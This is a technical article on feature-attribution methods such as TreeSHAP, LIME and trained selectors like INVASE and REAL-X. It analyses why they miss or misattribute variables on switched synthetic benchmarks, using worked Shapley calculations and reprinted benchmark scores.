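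The switch variable gets the remainder, which is a quarter of the active effects minus a quarter of the inactive ones. If the two branches had different averages, it would also get half the difference between them. Here both averages are zero, so knowing $x_5$ alone doesn't change the expected prediction, and its whole score comes from interactions. The active and inactive effects can cancel, leaving the switch variable with a score near zero in a row even though its sign determines which branch applies.

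When the branches are equally common, an inactive variable outranks an active one if its effect is more than three times as large. This happens in about 20% of rows if the two effects are normal with the same spread. Unequal branches make this worse for rows in the smaller branch. When that branch covers 10% of the data, its active variables are credited with 55% of their effects and the inactive ones with 45% of theirs. In the larger branch, the shares are 95% and 5%.

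### Syn4 worked out

In Syn4, $U$ is $x_1x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative and $\sum_{j=3}^{6}(x_j^2-1)$ otherwise. Each term of the sum averages zero, so the quarter rule applies to the sum directly. The product is harder to handle because $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is known. For a row with negative $x_{11}$, the contribution of $x_1$ depends on the order in which $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ become known.

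| Place of $x_1$ | Share of orders | Contribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| After both $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ | 1/3 | $x_1x_2$ |
| After $x_2$, before $x_{11}$ | 1/6 | $\tfrac12x_1x_2$ |
| Before $x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 |

These contributions average to $\tfrac13+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac5{12}$ of the product. By symmetry $x_2$ gets the same, and $x_{11}$ gets the remainder:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac{5}{12}x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_j=\tfrac14(x_j^2-1)\ \text{ for } j=3,\dots,6,$$

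$$\phi_{11}=\tfrac16x_1x_2-\tfrac14\sum_{j=3}^{6}(x_j^2-1).$$

The next table applies these formulas to a row chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Variable | Value | Exact Shapley value | True for this row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.25 | yes |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 0.75 | no, inactive branch |
| $x_4, x_5, x_6$ | 1 | 0 each | no, inactive branch |
| $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ | any | 0 each | no, never used |
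| $x_{11}$ | any negative number | −0.65 | yes |

The scores sum to 0.6, which is the row's $U$, so the attribution is correct by its own definition. Yet the top-ranked variable is $x_3$, which has no influence on $U$ in this row. Most of the score of $x_{11}$ also comes from $x_3$. If $x_{11}$ were positive, $x_3$ would raise $U$ to 3, and $x_{11}$ gets a negative score because this didn't happen.

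Such rows are common. When $x_{11}$ is negative, any given one of $x_3$ to $x_6$ outranks both $x_1$ and $x_2$ slightly more than half the time. The usual scoring can hide this problem. With $k=5$, the top five variables for the row in the table include all three true ones, so the row gets a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 40%, the same as a perfect ranking. The TPR drops only when at least three inactive variables outrank the product pair, or when $x_{11}$ falls outside the top five.

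Exact Shapley values do better on Syn4 rows with positive $x_{11}$, where the squares are active, than on rows where the product is active. Each active square gets three quarters of $x_j^2-1$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get only a twelfth of their product. An inactive product variable contributes only when its partner comes before it and the switch variable comes after it, which happens in one of the six possible orders of these three variables. $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore outrank a given active square in only about 3% of the rows with positive $x_{11}$.

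### What counts as a true variable

The answer key and the Shapley value correspond to different experiments on the row in the table. The experiment for the answer key holds $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ at their values and redraws $x_3$ to $x_6$ at random. $U$ stays at 0.6 every time. Ellinson and colleagues base their definition of the true variables on this test, so $x_3$ is not a true variable for this row.

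For the second, we start with a row about which nothing is known, so the average $U$ is 0, and reveal only that $x_3=2$. The average rises to 1.5 because half of all rows with $x_3=2$ follow the sum of squares. Revealing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone would leave it at 0. By this test, $x_3$ is the most informative variable in the row. Its Shapley score of 0.75 is the average of 1.5, for orders in which $x_{11}$ is still unknown when $x_3$ is revealed, and 0, for orders in which $x_{11}$ is already known.

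The right experiment depends on how the scores will be used. A rejected loan applicant who wants a different decision needs the first experiment, because improving a variable in the inactive branch would achieve nothing. Someone who wants to know why this prediction differs from the average can use the second, but has to read $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ together. The SHAP interaction values show why: $x_3$ has a main effect of 1.5, and its interaction with $x_{11}$ is −0.75 in each direction, so the three terms sum to zero.

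A related dispute is about whether Shapley values for classifiers agree with logical rules. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a variable relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for the prediction. Such a rule is a set of the row's values that guarantees the prediction, but would not if any value were dropped. The paper proves that for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant variable can outrank a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant variable has the largest absolute Shapley value.

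*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds the reverse failure, in which a relevant variable gets a score of zero, and concludes that Shapley values need not correlate with relevance. Much the same happens in Syn4 when $x_{11}$ is positive and $x_3=1$. There $x_3$ gets zero because $x_3^2$ equals its average, although raising $x_3$ to 2 would raise $U$ by 3.

These results are mathematically correct, but they don't determine which variables a benchmark should list, because relevance depends on what counts as the prediction. If the prediction is the exact value of $U$, the only irreducible rule for the row in the table uses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$, which agrees with the answer key. If the prediction is only the more likely label, which depends on the sign of $U$, then fixing $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.6$ and $x_3=2$ guarantees that $U$ is never negative. In one branch $U$ is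 0.6, and in the other the square of $x_3$ alone offsets the −4. None of the three conditions can be dropped, so $x_3$ is relevant under this definition.

The answer key also lists $x_1$ and $x_2$ regardless of the size of their product, so missing them in a row where the product is 0.001 lowers recovery as much as missing them where it is 3. Low recovery on a switched rule is therefore a good reason not to use Shapley values to pick out the active variables, but it isn't evidence that TreeSHAP computed the values incorrectly.

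### Variables off the decision path

A decision tree shows which variables it checked for each row. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) uses a tree that splits first on $x_1$, then on $x_2$ on the left side and on $x_3$ on the right, with leaves of −1 or +1. A row that goes left never reaches the split on $x_3$, yet both versions of TreeSHAP generally give $x_3$ a non-zero score. If every split divides the training rows evenly, the score is ¼ in absolute value, the same quarter share as in the switched rule.

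Campbell and colleagues propose that a variable off a row's decision path should get zero attribution, a property they call "local dummy player". Their method, Eject, achieves this with a new value function that follows only the row's path down the tree, stops at the first split on an unknown variable, and returns the value that node would have had as a leaf.

The difference was large in their experiments. They trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes to predict two-year disease-free survival after breast cancer surgery. Some genes that the forest hadn't used for a given patient got TreeSHAP scores about as large as that patient's average score. The path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP differed much less from each other than from Eject.

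Eject also has a drawback. In an XGBoost model of ten-year survival, the TreeSHAP scores showed a clear trend between pulse pressure and predicted mortality across patients, but the Eject scores blurred it. Campbell and colleagues recommend Eject for explaining a particular model's individual predictions, not for learning about patterns in the data.

For a switched rule, Eject works as intended only if the tree splits on the switch variable first. If a tree splits on the switch and then on one active variable, Eject gives that variable half its effect, the switch variable the other half, and the variables in the inactive branch nothing. But XGBoost's search is greedy, and in Syn4 the squared variables have the most effect on their own, so a tree will tend to split on some of $x_3$ to $x_6$ before it splits on $x_{11}$. Those variables are then on the path of every row, including rows where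 the target depends on the product, and Eject can give them credit there.

Filom and colleagues confirm in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that Eject depends on the order of the splits. They divide a square into four equally likely quarters and build two trees that compute the same function, one splitting on $x_1$ first and the other on $x_2$. For about 25% of rows, Eject ranks the two variables in opposite orders on the two trees. The variables are independent, so path-dependent TreeSHAP would give the same scores for both trees, apart from sampling error.

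Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same weakness when the variables are dependent, as the two fever-and-cough trees showed. In Filom and colleagues' example, the function is 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, it is 1 for negative $x_1$ and 2 for positive $x_1$. The variables are strongly related, since both are negative in 33% of rows, but only 1% have a positive $x_1$ with a negative $x_2$. For the 27% of rows where the function is 1, the example's parameters give these scores.

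| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on $x_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that a training algorithm would score both first splits almost equally. A slightly different sample could therefore change which variable ranks first without changing the model's predictions.

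Amoukou and colleagues measured how the error grows with correlation. They trained forests on a linear target with five variables and compared path-dependent TreeSHAP with the exact conditional values. TreeSHAP did well when the variables were independent. At a correlation of 0.7, it recovered on average 86% of the variables with the three highest and three lowest exact values, while their own estimator recovered 94%. These errors matter for the correlated variants of the benchmarks, but they can't explain poor recovery on the original Syn1 to Syn6.

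### Changing the background rows

Interventional TreeSHAP lets the user choose the background rows, so the user could choose them to match the answer key. Let $q$ be the share of background rows that follow the branch the explained row does not. In a Syn4 row with negative $x_{11}$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get $\tfrac12-\tfrac q6$ of their product, and each squared variable gets $\tfrac q2(x_j^2-1)$. The table shows the scores for the same row as before.

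| Background rows | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the row's own branch ($q=0$) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Half from each branch ($q=\tfrac12$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Only the other branch ($q=1$) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.50 | −1.30 |

If all reference rows come from the same branch as the explained row, the inactive variables get zero scores, but so does the switch variable, because $x_{11}$ has the same sign throughout the comparison. Adding rows from the other branch brings back both sets of scores. A reference row that copied the explained row's values of $x_3$ to $x_6$ and reversed the sign of $x_{11}$ would give the inactive variables exactly zero and generally leave the switch variable with a score, but building it requires already knowing which variables are inactive.

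## How TreeSHAP and LIME score on switched rules

Shapley scores did worse than the best method on switched rules in the first of these benchmarks. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each of their four datasets and explained it with six methods. These included LIME, their own selector L2X, and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model from a sample of groups of known variables. Kernel SHAP tied for first with L2X and one other method on exclusive-or, and all six scored almost perfectly on orange skin. L2X beat the other five on the nonlinear additive and switch datasets.

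Chen and colleagues published these results as box plots of the median rank, but a method can get a perfect median rank on the switch set without finding the switch variable. They also inferred from each network's error rate that it had learned the right variables, so a poor score could still be partly due to the network having learned the wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues measured TPR and FDR on Syn1 to Syn6 a year later. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* reprints their scores, shown here as TPR / FDR percentages. The "tree ranking" gives every row of data the same list of variables.

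| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | Tree ranking | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 100 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 |
| Syn4 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 54.7 / 39.0 | 79.5 / 21.8 |
| Syn5 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 56.8 / 37.5 | 74.8 / 26.3 |
| Syn6 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 83.3 / 16.7 |

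To compare the Syn4 and Syn5 scores with a baseline, we need to know how many variables each method picked, and the scores themselves reveal it. Let $h_-$ be the average number of true variables found in rows with negative $x_{11}$, which have three, and $h_+$ the number found in the other rows, which have five. With $k$ picks per row and half the rows in each branch,

$$\text{TPR}=\frac12\left(\frac{h_-}{3}+\frac{h_+}{5}\right),\qquad \text{FDR}=1-\frac{h_-+h_+}{2k}.$$

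For SHAP on Syn4, $k$ must have been 4, because $k=5$ would make $h_-$ negative and $k=3$ would make it larger than three. With $k=4$, the best fixed list scores 70% TPR and 37.5% FDR. On both Syn4 and Syn5, SHAP found a smaller share of the true variables than that list, but slightly fewer of its picks were wrong. On Syn6, where $k$ was 5, SHAP's TPR was 11 points higher than the best fixed list's.

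### The 2026 retest

Ellinson and colleagues repeated the comparison in their paper on Hide&Seek, their own trained selector. They tried Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP and kept TreeSHAP because it did better on the synthetic data. They used it to explain an XGBoost model trained on 10,000 rows, which they tuned to 100 trees, each at most five splits deep. The first three rows of the table give their medians over 20 runs, again as TPR / FDR in percent. The last two rows are calculated from the definitions.

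| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Best fixed list | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Random picks | 18 / 82 | 36 / 64 | 36 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 55 |

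TreeSHAP did well on the two sums, Syn2 and Syn3, but missed over a third of the true variables in the product. LIME did no better than chance on the product.

On Syn4 and Syn5, TreeSHAP did about as well as a fixed list that is the same for every row. Its FDR of 38% with five picks per row means an average of 3.1 correct variables, and the best fixed list gets 3.0. The list has the higher TPR because more of its correct picks are in rows with only three true variables, where each one adds more to TPR. On Syn6, TreeSHAP beat the list by 12 points, so its scores carried information about individual rows. Picking the four variables of the active branch and always leaving out the switch would have done better still, with a TPR of 80%.

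Because $k=5$ forces wrong picks in rows with only three true variables, Ellinson and colleagues repeated the scoring with smaller values of $k$.

| $k$ | TreeSHAP, Syn4 | TreeSHAP, Syn5 | LIME, Syn4 | LIME, Syn5 | Best fixed list | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 80 / 40 | 100 / 20 |
| 4 | 60 / 35 | 63 / 34 | 40 / 50 | 41 / 51 | 70 / 37.5 | 90 / 12.5 |
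| 3 | 46 / 34 | 48 / 32 | 30 / 50 | 30 / 50 | 60 / 33 | 80 / 0 |

Picking three variables instead of five would cut a perfect ranking's FDR from 20% to zero. TreeSHAP's FDR fell by only 4 to 6 points, so most of its errors don't come from having to pick five variables, and wrong variables often rank among its top three.

The $k=4$ scores can also be compared directly with the SHAP scores from Yoon and colleagues, which were 65 / 32 on Syn4 and 63 / 34 on Syn5. The two sets of scores differ by at most 5 points.

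### Where the misses fall

Solving the two equations above for TreeSHAP's scores gives separate results for the rows that follow the product and the rows that don't. These results are accurate to about 0.2 because the published scores are rounded medians.

| Picks | Syn4, $x_{11}<0$ (3 true) | Syn4, $x_{11}\ge0$ (5 true) | Syn5, $x_{11}<0$ (3 true) | Syn5, $x_{11}\ge0$ (5 true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
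| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

When the sum of squares applies in Syn4, TreeSHAP's first four picks are almost always correct. When the product applies, its five picks include on average 1.5 of the three true variables, compared with 1.4 for random picks. The overall TPR of 72% averages near-perfect recovery in one half of the data and near-chance recovery in the other.

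Exact Shapley values show the same tendency, since in Syn4 they give an inactive squared variable a larger share of its effect than they give an inactive product variable.

The same calculation explains LIME's scores. On Syn4, whether LIME picked three variables or four, none of its picks were true variables in the product rows and all of them were in the other rows. Using the four squared variables for every row would score exactly 40 / 50 with $k=4$, and using any three of them would score 30 / 50. LIME got the same scores. Although LIME is meant to explain individual rows, its top four variables on Syn4 were in effect the same for every row.

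### A hundred times more rows

If these errors came from a shortage of data, more rows should remove them. Ellinson and colleagues trained every method again on 1,000,000 rows, with one run per dataset.

| Method | Training rows | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 10,000 | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| TreeSHAP | 1,000,000 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 70 / 38 | 73 / 36 | 76 / 24 |
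| LIME | 10,000 | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| LIME | 1,000,000 | 24 / 76 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 2 | 55 / 49 | 50 / 53 | 51 / 49 |

With more data, TreeSHAP's recovery of the product on Syn1 rose from 64% to 98%, so the fitted model had caused the earlier low score. On the switched sets, TreeSHAP's recovery hardly changed. It rose slightly on Syn6 but stayed below the 80% that the active branch alone would give.

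The extra rows did change TreeSHAP's scores in Syn4. In the rows where the squares apply, it rose from 4.7 correct variables to all five. In the product rows, it fell from 1.5 to 1.2, slightly worse than random picks, though with a single run that drop could be noise.

This pattern is expected if the remaining errors come from the definition of the Shapley value, which more data cannot change. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) extends that argument from a single switch to any function made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions. It shows that a variable can get a non-zero Shapley value even if the formula for the row's region doesn't use it and the boundaries between regions don't depend on it. The result assumes independent variables and exact computation, so neither correlation nor estimation error causes it.

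But the definition explains only part of the error. If we apply the Syn4 formulas from the previous section to random rows, exact Shapley values of the true function would score about 83% TPR and 31% FDR with $k=5$. They would find about 2.1 of the three true variables in the product rows and 4.8 of five in the others. TreeSHAP with a million rows scored 70% TPR and 38% FDR, and found only 1.2 in the product rows. So the definition explains the drop from 100% TPR to about 83%, and something else must explain most of the remaining 13 points.

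The most likely cause is the size of the model. Ellinson and colleagues list one set of XGBoost settings, with 100 trees of depth five. A tree has to split on $x_{11}$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ along a single path to represent the product in Syn4, but the greedy search favours the squared variables and may use most of its few splits on them. Syn1 has no squared variables competing with the product for splits. A model that learned the squares well and the product badly would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores that are too small even by the Shapley definition.

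The million-row result therefore doesn't prove that the Shapley value definition is what limits TreeSHAP's scores. Ellinson and colleagues didn't compute exact Shapley values of the true function, and they report no runs with deeper or more numerous trees on these datasets. Finding that a larger model brought Syn4 to about 83 / 31 and no further would be much stronger evidence.

LIME's result on the product is harder to explain, because a linear fit close to a row should detect each variable's effect. Near a row with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, raising $x_1$ slightly raises the product by twice as much. Yet LIME stayed close to chance even with a million rows. Its settings may be responsible. Amoukou and Brunel cite a theoretical study of LIME on linear models in which changing one parameter can make an important variable's coefficient vanish, and they say that LIME's sampling distribution and neighbourhood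 width are set by rule of thumb. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to cover positive and negative values of $x_2$ roughly equally, the effect of $x_1$ averages out to about zero. The model that LIME explained could also be responsible, since Ellinson and colleagues describe XGBoost as the base model for SHAP only.

### How often each method finds the switch

In single runs of Syn4 to Syn6, Ellinson and colleagues found that, on average, TreeSHAP ranked $x_{11}$ among its top five features in 81% of rows and LIME did so in 18%. Picking five features at random would include it in 45% of rows.

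TreeSHAP can miss the switch, $x_{11}$, because its Shapley value comes from interactions, whose contributions cancel in some rows. LIME fits a sum of separate effects with no interaction term. The two branches have almost the same average, so LIME gives $x_{11}$ almost no weight if its samples cover both branches evenly.

A fixed list of variables gets 100% on this measure if it includes the switch, as the random forest's list apparently did on Syn4 and Syn5. Finding the switch is therefore a poor test of whether a method adapts to the row. It still matters to a reader of the scores, because the switch explains why the other variables count.

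### More variables, correlated variables and real columns

For the variant with 100 variables, Ellinson and colleagues reported the median F1 over 20 runs. The best fixed list has the same F1 as before, because the extra variables don't change which variables the target depends on.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 14 | 92 | 88 | 56 | 53 | 72 |
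| LIME | 2 | 100 | 78 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Best fixed list | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 68 | 60 |

F1 equals TPR on Syn1 and Syn6 because the number of picks equals the number of true variables, so these scores can be compared with the earlier ones. TreeSHAP fell from 64% to 14% on Syn1, the product, but stayed at 72% on Syn6. Both branches of Syn6 are sums in which each variable has its own effect, so the greedy search can still find these variables among the irrelevant ones. On Syn4 and Syn5, which contain the product, TreeSHAP scored well below the fixed list.

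The *Copula* paper also reprints Yoon and colleagues' 100-variable scores, which show the same contrast, with SHAP at 4.4% TPR on Syn1 and 62.5% on Syn6. That part of the reprinted table seems to contain errors, because SHAP's TPR and FDR on Syn1 add up to 90% when they should total 100%, and SHAP and LIME have identical scores on Syn5.

In the runs with correlated variables, both methods generally found the switch more often as the correlation rose.

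| Correlation | TreeSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 88% |

Correlation between variables can make the switch in Syn4 easier to detect. The product $x_1x_2$ averages zero when the variables are independent but 0.9 when their correlation is 0.9, while the sum of squares averages zero in both cases. With correlated variables, the two branches have different averages, so $x_{11}$ is related to the target by itself, and a method that detects only separate effects can find it. So a higher LIME score on correlated variables is not evidence that LIME handles switches better.

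Ellinson and colleagues don't state which version of TreeSHAP they used. The version makes no difference to their main scores, but it could affect the scores from tests with correlated variables.

The test closest to practice uses real columns from the Californian census data. Longitude determines which of three formulas sets the target, and each formula uses two of the six other columns, such as median income and house age. Each row therefore has three true variables out of seven, which are longitude and the two columns in its formula. Ellinson and colleagues report that a median of 74% of TreeSHAP's picks were true variables over ten runs, compared with 56% for LIME. Random picks would give 43%.

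A fixed list, the same for every district, would name longitude and the two columns for the most common region. If the three regions were equally common, this list would score 56% TPR, the same as LIME. It would match TreeSHAP's 74% only if one region held about 61% of the districts, so TreeSHAP probably used information from individual rows here. None of these scores measures how well XGBoost had learned the three formulas, so TreeSHAP's missing 26% could come from the model, the correlated columns or the Shapley definition.

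### Benchmarks run by the authors of a rival method

The scores in this section all come from researchers who were proposing alternatives to SHAP and LIME. Chen and colleagues proposed L2X, Yoon and colleagues proposed INVASE, and Ellinson and colleagues proposed Hide&Seek, which scored 99 / 4, 97 / 3 and 98 / 4 on the three switched sets. Amoukou and Brunel, who supplied the theory, also propose an alternative, R-LOCO. It measures how much worse a model's prediction gets without a variable, averaged over groups of rows that respond alike.

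Ellinson and colleagues took some care over SHAP, although authors promoting their own method have little reason to get the best out of competing methods. They tuned its model, chose the better of two algorithms, reported smaller values of $k$ and published their code. Their SHAP scores also agree with those of Yoon and colleagues, who were promoting a different method.

L2X's scores show how a single run can misrepresent a method. On Syn4, Yoon and colleagues reported 79.5 / 21.8 for L2X, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* reported 78.5 / 22.0. In the 2026 retest, L2X scored 36 / 65 with the same $k=4$, which is what random picks would get. Its TPR on Syn1 fell from 100% to 30%. With a million training rows, it recovered to 100% on Syn1 and to 83% on Syn4 with $k=5$, so it could learn these rules, and its scores with 10,000 rows reflect that particular run more than the method.

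If someone trains XGBoost with these settings and reads the top five TreeSHAP scores as a list of the variables that decided the row, about 38% of that list is wrong on Syn4 and Syn5. A benchmark of this kind can measure that error, but it can't show that TreeSHAP computed its scores incorrectly.

The key also favours trained selectors. Hide&Seek and INVASE learn to predict the label from as few variables as possible, which scores well against the key, and unlike TreeSHAP they don't have to select five variables in every row. The 27-point gap between Hide&Seek and TreeSHAP on Syn4 therefore reflects differences both in what the two methods measure and in how well their models learned the rule.

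## Why trained selectors leave out the switch variable

On switched rules, trained selectors such as INVASE often leave out the switch variable, though most of the variables they list matter. TreeSHAP instead adds variables from the inactive branch, which have no effect on the row. On Syn4, Ellinson and colleagues measured an FDR of 4% for INVASE and 38% for TreeSHAP, but INVASE picked the switch variable, $x_{11}$, in only about half the rows.

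*Have We Learned to Explain?* gives a medical example of why this matters. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will survive. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that lists the scan but not the troponin level hides why the scan matters.

### Two networks and a penalty

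L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek each train two neural networks. The selector reads the whole row and decides which variables to keep. The predictor sees only what the selector kept and predicts the label from it. INVASE and REAL-X train the selector to minimise the average of

$$-\log q(y \mid x_S) + \lambda\,|S|,$$

where $S$ is the list for the row, $q(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each listed variable. Adding a variable lowers this loss only if it improves the prediction by more than $\lambda$.

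L2X, by Chen and colleagues, has no such penalty. Instead, the user sets the number of variables it picks, $k$, which is the same for every row.

Keeping or dropping a variable is an all-or-nothing choice, but the usual training methods for neural networks need smooth changes. L2X therefore uses a smooth approximation of the choice during training. Yoon and colleagues instead trained INVASE's selector by reinforcement learning, which samples lists of variables and adjusts the selector based on the results. They added a third network as a baseline for this training.

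The predictor has a fixed number of input slots, eleven in Syn4, no matter how few variables the selector picks. L2X and INVASE put a zero in the slot of each variable the selector leaves out.

### How the switch variable disappears

A correct selector for Syn4 always lists $x_{11}$, along with $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative and $x_3$ to $x_6$ otherwise. Suppose that during training the selector starts to leave out $x_{11}$ whenever it is negative.

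1. In those rows, the predictor finds a zero in slot 11. In all other rows, it finds a positive number.
2. A normally distributed variable is almost never exactly zero, so a zero there means that $x_{11}$ is missing.
3. Because $x_{11}$ is missing only when it is negative, the predictor learns to apply the product rule whenever it finds a zero.
4. The predictions are as accurate as before, since only the sign of $x_{11}$ matters. The list is one variable shorter in half the rows, so the average loss falls by $\lambda/2$.

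This is called leakage, because information about $x_{11}$ reaches the predictor through the choice of variables instead of through a listed value. The selector could equally leave out $x_{11}$ when it is positive. It could also leave $x_{11}$ out of every row, because the branch can be identified from whether slots 1 and 2 or slots 3 to 6 are filled. The table gives the TPR that each strategy would produce if the selector made no other mistakes.

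| Rows without $x_{11}$ on the list | Variables saved per row | TPR, Syn4 and Syn5 | TPR, Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Those with $x_{11}<0$ | 0.5 | 83% | 90% |
| Those with $x_{11}\ge 0$ | 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 1 | 73% | 80% |

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of the problem and a small example. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ with 90% probability if $c=1$, and equals $b$ with 90% probability if $c=0$. The selector picks only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$.

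If we know only that $a=1$, label 1 has a 70% chance, the average of 90% and 50%. If we also know that the selector chose $a$, we can infer that $c=1$, which raises the chance to 90%. Puli and colleagues call a selection "encoding" when, as here, the choice of variables carries information about the label beyond the values of those variables.

They also show that two common tests of explanations, ROAR and FRESH, fail to detect this problem. Both tests remove the listed variables and check whether a new model can still predict the label from the rest. In this example it can't, because once $a$ is removed from a row with $c=1$, neither $b$ nor $c$ is related to the label. The selection that leaves out the switch therefore gets the best possible score.

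### What the theorems prove

*Have We Learned to Explain?* identified the problem in 2021. It proves that if each branch uses a different set of variables, the solution with the lowest loss never lists the switch variable.

It also proves that when labels have no noise and there are no more classes than variables, the best solution selects at most one variable per row, because the choice of variable can itself encode the label. L2X came close to this on images of handwritten digits. It kept one pixel per image, yet its predictor identified 96% of the digits correctly. A separately trained predictor got only 11% right from the same pixels, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

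Ellinson and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2026. It applies to any variable that affects the label only through the range it falls in, as $x_{11}$ does through its sign. They start with the correct selector and predictor, and assume that $\lambda$ is small enough for the correct selector to list every relevant variable. They then make the selector drop the switch variable when it falls in one range, and make the predictor treat a missing switch variable as being in that range. The predictions stay the same in every row, but some lists get shorter, so the correct pair can't have the lowest loss.

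The argument works for any of the ranges, including the most common one, so the switch variable can go missing in at least that range's share of rows, which is 50% in Syn4 to Syn6. Unlike the 2021 result, this theorem doesn't require the branches to use different variables. If the rule were $x_1x_2$ for negative $x_{11}$ and $-x_1x_2$ otherwise, both branches would use $x_1$ and $x_2$. A predictor couldn't tell the branch from which of those two variables were selected, but it still could from a zero in slot 11.

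Ellinson and colleagues point out that 50% is not a prediction or an upper limit, because training may never find the solution they construct and other solutions may drop the variable more often. For Syn4 to Syn6, the 2021 theorem already describes a solution that drops it in every row.

### How often selectors find the switch

In Ellinson and colleagues' 20 runs of each switched dataset, INVASE picked $x_{11}$ in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek picked it in a median of 100%. Earlier tests found a similar gap. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports 41%, 47% and 38% for INVASE on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, and 100% for REAL-X on all three. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) reports 56% for INVASE on Syn4 and 41% on Syn5, and again 100% for REAL-X.

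INVASE's TPR closely fits the leakage explanation. Ellinson and colleagues report 90%, 83% and 90% on the three datasets, matching the values in the table above for a selector that drops $x_{11}$ on one side of zero and makes no other mistakes. When they added $x_{11}$ to every list that lacked it, the TPR rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%. Without this change, training on a million rows instead of 10,000 gave 90%, 84% and 90%, as expected if leaving out $x_{11}$ lowers the loss.

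The share of rows where a selector leaves out the switch can vary a lot between runs. With a correlation of 0.1 between the inputs, INVASE picked the switch in only 6% of rows, averaged over one run on each dataset, which is close to the solution that never picks it. INVASE picked the switch in 55% of rows with no correlation and in 72% with a correlation of 0.2.

L2X's rates are weaker evidence of leakage because, with $k=5$, the list has room for the switch in every row and omitting it has no benefit. The L2X runs with 10,000 rows also did little better than random picks, which would include $x_{11}$ in 45% of rows. The 2021 test is more informative because it used $k=4$ on Syn4 and Syn5, where the four variables of the larger branch fill the list. L2X picked the switch in 24% of rows on Syn4 and 31% on Syn5, compared with 62% on Syn6, where $k$ was 5.

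### Training the predictor separately

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes REAL-X, a method that keeps the two networks from coordinating. Its predictor trains on random lists that include each variable with 50% probability, regardless of the variable's value. A missing $x_{11}$ then gives no information about its sign, so the predictor has to average over both branches, and its predictions get worse when the switch is left out.

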